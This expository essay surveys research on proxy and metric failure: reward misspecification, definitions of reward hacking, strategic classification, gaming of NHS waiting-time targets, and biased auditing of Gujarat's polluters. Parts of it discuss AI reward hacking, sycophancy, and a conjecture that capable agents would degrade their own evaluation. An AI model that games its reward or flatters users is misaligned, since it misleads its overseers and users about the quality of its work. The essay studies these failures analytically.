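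Suppose that each unit of effort on correctness also does as much for maintainability as 0.2 units of direct effort. The ideal is now to put about 69% of effort into correctness, for a total of 1.50. The programmer on the bonus puts all of it there and achieves 1.45, a loss of under 4%, compared with 17% before. If the spillover is 0.5, putting all the effort into correctness is ideal, so the bonus causes no loss.

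Wang and Huang claim that such spillovers weaken the under-investment without eliminating it, as long as the correlation between qualities is imperfect. The example with a spillover of 0.5 is a counterexample, because the programmer could still work on maintainability separately but has no reason to. Spillovers can also be harmful. A patch that treats each tested input as a special case may pass the tests but be harder to maintain, which makes the loss larger than in the original model.

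The same paper proposes a "distortion index" for predicting which qualities an AI system will overdo. A quality's index is its effective weight in the reward divided by its true weight. A developer could estimate the effective weights from the reward model and the true weights by asking experts or users. Wang and Huang claim that, if all qualities have the same returns to effort, a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1.

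This is wrong in general, because a quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort. Suppose three qualities have equal true weight and λ = 0.9. The reward weights the first at 10 and the second at 1.1, and leaves out the third. The effective weights are then 9.1, 1.09 and 0.1. With square-root returns, the second quality gets 1.4% of the effort when it should get a third, because the first draws effort away from both of the others.

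Only the highest and lowest values of the index give a firm prediction. Those are enough to predict sycophancy, one of Wang and Huang's examples, in which a language model tells users what they want to hear. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward may overvalue user satisfaction more than any other quality, and the model will then put too much effort into satisfying users.

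### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs. Using a tool well is a quality of its own, and so is combining it properly with another tool. If a fraction α of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with T tools has at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

qualities to evaluate. This number grows with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, and each quality costs at least some fixed amount to check, the share of qualities covered eventually approaches zero.

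Suppose that half of all pairs interact and the company can afford ten checks per tool. With 10 tools, the formula gives about 33 qualities, and the company could check them all. With 100 tools, it could check 39% of about 2,600 qualities, and with 1,000 tools, only 4% of about 250,000. The result therefore applies to very large toolsets, and it assumes that each quality needs a separate check.

From this they conclude that, with enough tools, the distortion will exceed that of any system with a fixed share of unmeasured qualities. They rely on the idea that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which their main result doesn't establish. In fact the idea can fail within their own model. Return to the programmer's figures, but with many equally valuable qualities in place of two. If the measure covers a share k of them, the fraction of the ideal value that the agent achieves is

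(k + 0.2 × (1 − k)) / √(k + 0.04 × (1 − k)).

If the agent gives unmeasured qualities no weight at all, the fraction is simply √k. The two cases are very different:

| Share of qualities measured | Value achieved, unmeasured weight 0.2 | Value achieved, unmeasured weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 in 6 | 75% | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 3% |

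If the agent gives unmeasured qualities a weight of 0.2, the loss is greatest when the measure covers one quality in six. The loss almost disappears when coverage is very low, because diminishing returns limit the effort the agent puts into the few measured qualities, and it spreads the rest sensibly. If the agent gives unmeasured qualities no weight, lower coverage is always worse. The effect of adding tools therefore depends heavily on how the agent treats unrewarded qualities, which is an assumption of the model.

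A further objection is that one check of the final outcome might cover many interactions at once. If an assistant has to search for a file, edit it and run a program, and the program gives the right answer, the tools probably worked together well enough. Wang and Huang reply that a single score, however complex the evaluator that produces it, is only one dimension of feedback and so covers only one dimension of quality.

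This confuses the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect a score. In their own model, the agent maximises a single number, a weighted sum of many qualities. If that sum included every quality that mattered, with the correct weights, the agent would do exactly what the principal wanted.

There is still something to the reply. A single score doesn't reveal which step went wrong, and an outcome check misses anything that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a password that the assistant leaves in a log file. The number of such side effects may well grow with the number of tools. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities left out of its evaluation, which would be a useful experiment, but they don't report having run it. (They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would begin to degrade the evaluation itself.)

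### Pushing the measure to its limit

The programmer stopped at 96% because she still cared a little about maintainability. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an agent that optimizes only the proxy and keeps raising it.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. Utility, the state's value to the principal, rises continuously with each attribute, and so does a cost. Only states with a cost of zero or less are feasible, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The principal gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those, and the robot increases the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

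If the state settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not have settled yet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommendation system as an example. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the total starts at 18 and may reach 20 before ending at 14.1, with no diversity or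 well-being left. In their own simulation, utility also rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, take the states that satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring the floors, and have a utility of at least u. The theorem concerns whether this set is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, one can't keep going in any direction without reaching a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. The set is compact for every u if and only if the following is true:

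Optimising a proxy of the kind described eventually brings utility down to any given level u, or below it, if the floor of any one attribute that the proxy omits is low enough.

If the proxy only comes close to its maximum from time to time, utility may rise above u, but it keeps returning to u or below. Diminishing returns and rising costs both help make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the set is compact if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, every attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of cost never rises and approaches zero as the attribute grows.

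The proposed remedies include revising the proxy over time and building a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain such a robot made would be real. But it's hard to build a robot that preserves attributes nobody has listed.

### How much balance the argument needs

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. His example in *Against Proxy Optimization* has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the constraint is

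2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total utility of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation then drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25. Under the same proxy and constraint, this is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

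Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee that optimisation does harm. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough. If beauty could fall to −1, even the world that started at (2, 2) would end up worse off, at about 3.29.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level, every state that satisfies the cost constraint has at least that much utility. The set of these states is unbounded, because the constraint lets features fall without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states exactly as before, and maximising happiness still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

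This doesn't make the theorem wrong. It is about losses without limit, and a utility function with a minimum can't have those. But most people who worry about a metric are worried about an ordinary loss, and Neth offers two conditions that fit this better:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

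Minimal Balance implies that the state with the highest proxy is not the best state. It holds from both starting points, even though optimisation improved the world that began at (2, 2). Actual Balance implies that optimisation will eventually leave things worse than they are now. It fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

Some omissions satisfy neither condition. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility.

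Actual Balance is plausible in many cases. An academic department that rewards only the number of papers could probably publish more and still do better research, but if the papers had no significance, no number of them would make up for it. However, the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it includes the claim that losing the omitted feature entirely would be worse than the present. The model adds only that unlimited optimisation causes that loss. As Neth acknowledges, the model does not specify how long this takes. A department that stops well before significance reaches zero may still come out ahead.

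The argument also assumes that every feature competes for the same resources, which is why it covers proxies that merely correlate with the goal. Suppose only x matters, but the proxy is y because the two have tended to go together. If both use the same limited resources, the optimiser will eventually sacrifice x to get more y, however strong the correlation was beforehand. But if y also produces x, as careful thought about a patch can make it easier to maintain, the optimiser need not sacrifice x.

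Neth measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. The ideal loss is the best feasible utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to. In the example with happiness and beauty, it is about 2.40, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much utility to find and maximise true utility instead. The actual loss is the utility at the starting point minus the utility that the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) but −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

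Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical work on AI often compares an agent's performance with the best possible, although an agent can fall well short of that and still be useful. They propose counting performance as detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent. This is a better baseline than the starting state when things would have changed anyway. To distinguish a catastrophe from a minor accident, such as a robot knocking over a vase, they measure how far the outcome falls from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

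### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies whether there are proxies that never rank two options the wrong way round. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value under a reward function is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher value than another under the first function but a lower value under the second. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

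*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as whether the robot cleans a room isn't left to chance. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

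If the robot can act at random, one possible policy is to clean only the attic, one time in ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives this policy a value of 0.1 and gives a policy that always cleans only the kitchen a value of 0. Their true values are 0.1 and 1, so the proxy reverses their order and is hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy reachable by a small enough change to its probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either at least one of them gives every policy in the set the same value, or the two rank all the policies in the same order, as they do when one reward is always double the other. The paper's abstract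 mentions only the first case.

The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts. These are the number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each situation, again with later occasions discounted. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, and neither is constant, then from any point in an open set, some small step within the set raises one and lowers the other.

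The result still applies when the policies are restricted to those with close to the maximum value, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function there is another that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this second result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

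Almost every proxy for a learning system is hackable by this definition, but a hackable proxy need not do harm. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3). But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy by the true reward.

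Even when a mistaken ranking could matter, the agent may never encounter the two policies involved, or their true values may differ only slightly. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be very good in reality. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They accept that their definition may be too strict.

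Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy that gives 1 for each room would not be hackable under this definition, because maximising it means cleaning the whole house, and no policy does better than that.

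Finding out how often real proxies do harm then requires experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who hand-wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. The settings weren't a random sample, so this proportion may not hold for the rewards people use in general.

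## How the measured respond to a known measure

The programmer with a bonus for correctness could only divide her effort between two qualities. People who know the rule that decides their score usually have more options. They may improve at the work, game the measure so that the score rises without any benefit to the goal, or change who or what is measured. A school that enters only its best pupils for an exam gets a higher pass rate, although no pupil has learned more and nobody has cheated. All three responses can raise the score by the same amount, so the score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

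### Causes, effects and shared causes

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students now have a reason to ask questions even when they don't want the answers, and the extra questions may get in the way of learning. The teacher's observation was correct, but perhaps some students asked more and learned more because they were interested in the subject, and the new grade doesn't make anyone more interested.

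Whether raising an indicator advances the goal depends on how the two are connected. If students learn by asking questions, more questions will lead to more learning. But if students ask more because they have already learned more, or if interest causes both, extra questions won't increase learning, and the old correlation will weaken. Data from before the indicator became a target usually can't show which explanation is right, because all three produce the same correlation.

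Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure causal if the person in charge is the one acting to raise the metric. For example, scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some students are good at tests in general. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, the scores will probably agree less than before, and selecting students by one of them will work less well. The person in charge can also hold constant some step between the goal and the metric. Suppose that skilled programmers get good references because they have finished impressive projects. If a college gives every student the same finished project, references no longer depend on skill. The crudest method is to change the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

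The failure is adversarial if someone whose aims differ from the measurer's pushes up the measure, often because of a reward. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza describes how the French government of colonial Hanoi paid citizens for rats' tails to reduce the number of rats. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, presumably because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The reward gave people a reason to look for ways of getting tails that the government hadn't considered.

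An agent can exploit a measure even if nobody rewards it for a high score. Suppose the software company hires the applicants who do best on a coding test, and some applicants have a knack for tests. A recruiter can put forward applicants who have this knack and who also pay the recruiter a high commission. The company then favours the applicants the recruiter prefers, as in one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models.

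It would be convenient if a rule based only on effects of the goal always led to gaming. But exam results are an effect of knowledge, and students do study for exams. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a mathematical example of this. With one choice of numbers, an applicant who practises p more and raises her test score by s gains s and pays a cost of

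p² − p × s + s²/2.

Her skill rises by p, but the rule rewards only the score. Without practising, her best choice is s = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If she also practises, her best choice is p = 1 and s = 2, for a net gain of 1. She therefore practises, because practice makes a higher score easier to reach. If the middle term were + p × s, her best choice would be p = −1, and her skill would fall.

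### A game between a Jury and a Contestant

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out that if schools used the number of books for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. They model the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded features. The Contestant sees the rule and can pay to change those features. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the Contestant's original features.

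Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, and the Contestant's payoff is this number minus the cost of any changes. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes the changes needed for acceptance only if they cost less than 2. The Jury can allow for this when it chooses the rule.

Suppose the software company needs programmers with a skill of at least 70 out of 100. Its coding test gives whole-number scores that equal skill if nobody prepares. The job is worth £6,000 to each applicant. Memorising old test questions costs £200 per point of score and adds no skill, while studying costs £400 per point and adds an equal number of points of skill. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant with a skill of 60 can pass by memorising for £2,000 or studying for £4,000. She memorises because it is cheaper, and the company hires someone unqualified.

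The company could follow Hardt and colleagues and raise the pass mark to 99. Nobody will spend £6,000 or more to get the job, so applicants will memorise enough to gain at most 29 points, and only those with a skill of 70 or more will pass. The company now makes no mistakes, but most qualified applicants have to memorise old questions to get a job they could already do. Someone with a skill of 75 spends £4,800. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same burden on people whom the Jury could easily have recognised as qualified without the threat of gaming. Nobody's skill improves either. The game doesn't allow for improvement, because the Jury's accuracy depends only on the original features.

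Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when the costs of changing features have a simple form. For example, each set of features could have a price, with the cost of a change equal to the increase in price. They proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and substantial errors in the assumed costs. However, they simulated the spammers' responses with a cost model, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how real spammers would behave.

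The company might prefer to keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because people can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who have to estimate the rule this way.

### Rules that induce real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can get people to make the kind of effort the evaluator wants. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to one of them.

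If only the test counts, the student gets the best grade by cheating. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. When marks are proportional to effort, as they are here, studying is the best choice for any test weight between one third and two thirds.

The student would need 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, to gain the marks that an hour of studying adds. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if this replacement takes at least as long as the studying, some weighting of the marks will get the student to put all their effort into studying. If it takes less time, no rule that rewards higher marks can do so. For example, if an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the replacement would take 40 minutes in total, and the teacher would need to change the assignments instead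 of the grading.

Their theorem covers any number of actions and features. If some rule that rewards higher feature values can induce a particular pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. Whether a pattern can be induced doesn't depend on how much time people have or how quickly returns diminish, although the weights needed to induce it do depend on these. The theorem assumes that people respond optimally and that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature.

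The software company can use the same idea. It returns to a pass mark of 70 but adds a live exercise with the same pass mark. Rehearsing stock answers for the exercise costs £250 per point. Studying still costs £400 per point but now raises both scores, while gaming both would cost £450. The results for the applicant with a skill of 60 are as follows:

| Rule | Her cheapest response | Cost | Skill afterwards | Hired? |
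|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only, pass mark 70 | Memorise | £2,000 | 60 | Yes |
| Test only, pass mark 99 | Give up | £0 | 60 | No |
| Test and exercise, pass mark 70 | Study | £4,000 | 70 | Yes |
| The same, if rehearsing costs £150 per point | Memorise and rehearse | £3,500 | 60 | Yes |

The last row shows that a cheap guide to the live exercise would be enough to make gaming worthwhile again.

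The company's rule is pass or fail, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to classifiers and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another.

### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

The teacher in the classroom example already knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't. Miller and colleagues argue that designers need this kind of knowledge. In one of their examples, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code is public. Rewarding contributions improves applicants if contributing makes people more skilled, but not if skilled people simply contribute more.

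Suppose the company had a procedure that always found a rule that would improve skill or, if none existed, reported that. The company knows that contributions and skill are directly linked but not which causes which. It uses the procedure to look for a rule that would work if applicants could change only their contributions. If the procedure finds one, contributions must cause skill, because otherwise changing them would not improve skill. If it finds none, skill must cause contributions. The company could repeat this for every linked pair of variables to learn the direction of every causal link, which it generally couldn't learn from observational data alone.

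The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first would improve the second on average. This is true in many standard models, but it fails if, for example, contributions improve some people's skill and reduce others' by the same amount.

The theorem covers only procedures that work in every case, so a company could still find a good rule by luck. It could also try several rules and see which ones improved skill, but that would be a causal experiment and would need a measure of skill that applicants hadn't gamed. Miller and colleagues say their theorems are not "hardness results per se", because designers can still do causal research.

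They define improvement as the average change in the goal when people respond to the rule. They say that a rule incentivises improvement if this average is positive and gaming otherwise. This distinction is rather coarse, because a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if most people game it, and a rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming.

The definition is also written from the point of view of whoever sets the rule, though people can harm themselves by responding to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps. Families might avoid help they need for fear of being rated high-risk.

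### Selecting easy cases

People can also improve a score by choosing what it covers. Manheim notes that, all else equal, students who take easier classes get higher grades. A college that selects on grades may therefore favour students who care more about grades than about challenging themselves, even if no student changes classes because of the policy. If students do respond by choosing easier classes, their grades will be even less informative.

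The consequences can be worse in medicine. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) mentions anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who stand to gain most from surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year, of whom 10 have a 10% risk of dying, and expects one death among those 10 and one among the other 90. If she turns the 10 away, her expected death rate falls from 2% to 1.1%, even though she operates no better than before and every death is still recorded.

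Bevan and Hood doubt that adjusting surgeons' figures for each patient's risk can solve the problem, because deaths are so rare that a single extra one has a dramatic effect on a surgeon's figures for the year. A cautious surgeon might therefore avoid risky patients even if the adjustment were correct on average.

### Waiting times in the English health service

Bevan and Hood mainly study the "star ratings" that England introduced for its National Health Service in 2001. Each NHS organisation, such as a hospital or ambulance trust, received a single published score of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which were "key targets". Managers of organisations that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not publish such ratings or tie performance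 directly to rewards and sanctions.

Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using these departments. At the end of March 2003, almost no patients on the waiting list in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

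From 1996, ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The target became a key one for their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust achieved nearly 70%. The target itself had not changed, so the higher stakes probably made the difference.

Some of the reported improvement was false. An inspection found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had reclassified slower responses. Changing the record is tampering, though Bevan and Hood call it gaming. Auditors also found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these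 cases appeared deliberate, while in others junior staff had followed incorrect procedures.

Other responses did not involve altering records. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. To meet a target for finding emergency patients a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

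Targets can also discourage good performance. Ambulance trusts seemed to aim for 75% and no more, and organisations already above a target may let their performance slip. One response is to base each year's target on the previous year's results, but managers then have a reason to hold back so that the next target is easier. Bevan and Hood note that fixing either problem tends to make the other worse.

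They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because there was no systematic audit. Some of their figures suggest that a good part of it was. In independent patient surveys, the share who reported being seen in accident and emergency within four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, which is probably too high.

Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. Unless the checks missed a great deal, false records are unlikely to explain most of the difference between England and the rest of the UK. Hospitals may still have treated these patients sooner at the expense of others.

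Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads, because honest organisations see others get better ratings by gaming and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed, but these studies covered different practices and didn't follow the same organisations over time.

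### Competition and other checks

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that any system that pursues a goal through a proxy risks "proxy failure". Its examples come from markets, institutions and living organisms, and some involve no intention to cheat. According to one theory, peahens came to prefer males with large tails because the tails were a sign of fitness, and this preference led to ever larger tails until the disadvantages outweighed the advantage in attracting mates.

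Whether this is a failure is debatable. Evolution has no goal, and a male that attracts more mates may well have more offspring despite his tail. The description fits better if the goal is for the peahen to find a healthy mate.

Braganza, one of the paper's four authors, says in the interview that pressure on a proxy doesn't necessarily make it useless, and that much of their work is about what limits the damage. Competition between firms is one limit. If a firm's internal performance indicators led it to make unusable products, it would go out of business, so its managers have a strong reason to watch for the problem. The peacock's tail has a similar limit, because a bird with too large a tail is less likely to survive.

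But competition can also cause the problem. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors. If universities hire researchers on their publication records, for instance, more competition for jobs will put researchers under more pressure to improve those records. Competition between firms helps because customers can reject a bad product however good the firm's internal indicators are. But firms compete for profit, which Braganza describes as another proxy. A firm can make a profit while damaging the environment, and he suggests carbon taxes as one way to correct this.

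Another common response is to add a new proxy for whatever the old ones have undermined. Braganza thinks that using several proxies is almost always useful, but people may then neglect something else, which calls for another proxy. Biologists and social scientists have observed this pattern, now known as the "proxy treadmill", in many systems. Each new proxy takes time and money, and in a hospital the paperwork can leave less of both for treating patients.

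Outside supervision can also limit the damage, but only if the supervisors don't depend on the same proxy. Bevan and Hood note that the bodies supervising Soviet enterprises tolerated or even encouraged gaming because they had an interest in the same indicators as the enterprises.

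## Who does the measuring and who pays them

Like the Soviet supervisors, other measurers may have interests that can affect the scores they give, especially if they have to use judgment. They may want to keep a client, please an employer or finish early.

This can happen without lying. Suppose someone checks 100 of the coding assistant's patches after training. She finds 70 that clearly work, 20 that clearly don't and 10 doubtful ones, half of which work, so the true number is 75. She reports 80 if she accepts all the doubtful patches and 70 if she rejects them all. She could defend either number, and her choice may well depend on who pays her.

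### Four ways to arrange a measurement

In self-report, the party being measured does the measuring. This is cheap, and nobody knows the work better, but errors tend to favor the result that benefits that party. That is usually a high score, but an AI developer might want a high score on a coding test and a low one on a test of whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

Teachers in Chicago's public schools gave the standardised tests that officials used to judge their schools, and had access to the answer sheets afterwards. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classes with both unusually large gains in scores that disappeared the following year and identical runs of answers from many pupils. They estimated that a teacher or administrator had cheated, for example by altering answers, in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in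 incentives had a strong effect on cheating. When officials later retested some classes under tighter control, scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, but hardly at all in classes with large gains and no suspicious answers. The method would have missed teachers who altered answers less clumsily, so the true rate may be higher.

Errors also tend to favor the measured party when it chooses and pays an outside measurer, because the measurer wants repeat business. The client doesn't have to ask for a favorable report if it can replace any measurer who writes an unfavorable one. Competition between measurers makes the bias worse, because they are competing for the business of the party they measure.

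Credit ratings are a well-known case, since many rating agencies are paid by the companies that issue the debt. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the issuers and the other charging investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain part of the results.

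If the principal pays the measurer, the measured party can't withhold the fee, although it can still offer a bribe. Errors then tend to favor what the principal wants to hear. A customer that pays the software company for each working patch would rather the measurer count 70 patches than 80. A minister who has promised better schools may prefer a flattering number. Only a principal who mainly wants to know the truth has no reason to reward errors in either direction.

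The last possibility is a common pool, a fund that many parties pay into and somebody else spends. If the fund's manager also decides who measures whom, no single client can reward leniency. But a measurer who gets the same fee for any report can save money by not measuring, so errors tend towards the number that takes the least effort to produce and attracts the least attention. And if all the money comes from one industry, measurers may still be lenient towards that industry as a whole.

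An auditor who cares only about money will invent a reading if

cost saved by not measuring + value of the client's goodwill > chance of detection × loss if detected.

Paying auditors from a pool and assigning them centrally makes the client's goodwill less valuable to them. It doesn't change how much they save by doing less work or their chance of being caught, so a pooled system also needs some check on the auditors.

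### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had several safeguards on paper. The Board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an inaccurate auditor. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

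Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. According to a 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues, many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting.

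The researchers and the Board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010, on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
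- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would choose. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

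Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings of the same pollutants at the same places, under both systems.

Under the old system, 55.7% of the back-check readings were within the legal limit. The auditors' readings were within it 28.8 percentage points more often. Since about 44% of readings should have shown a violation, the auditors' reports concealed roughly two thirds of the violations. (This is a net figure, so the share would be higher if auditors also reported some violations that didn't exist.)

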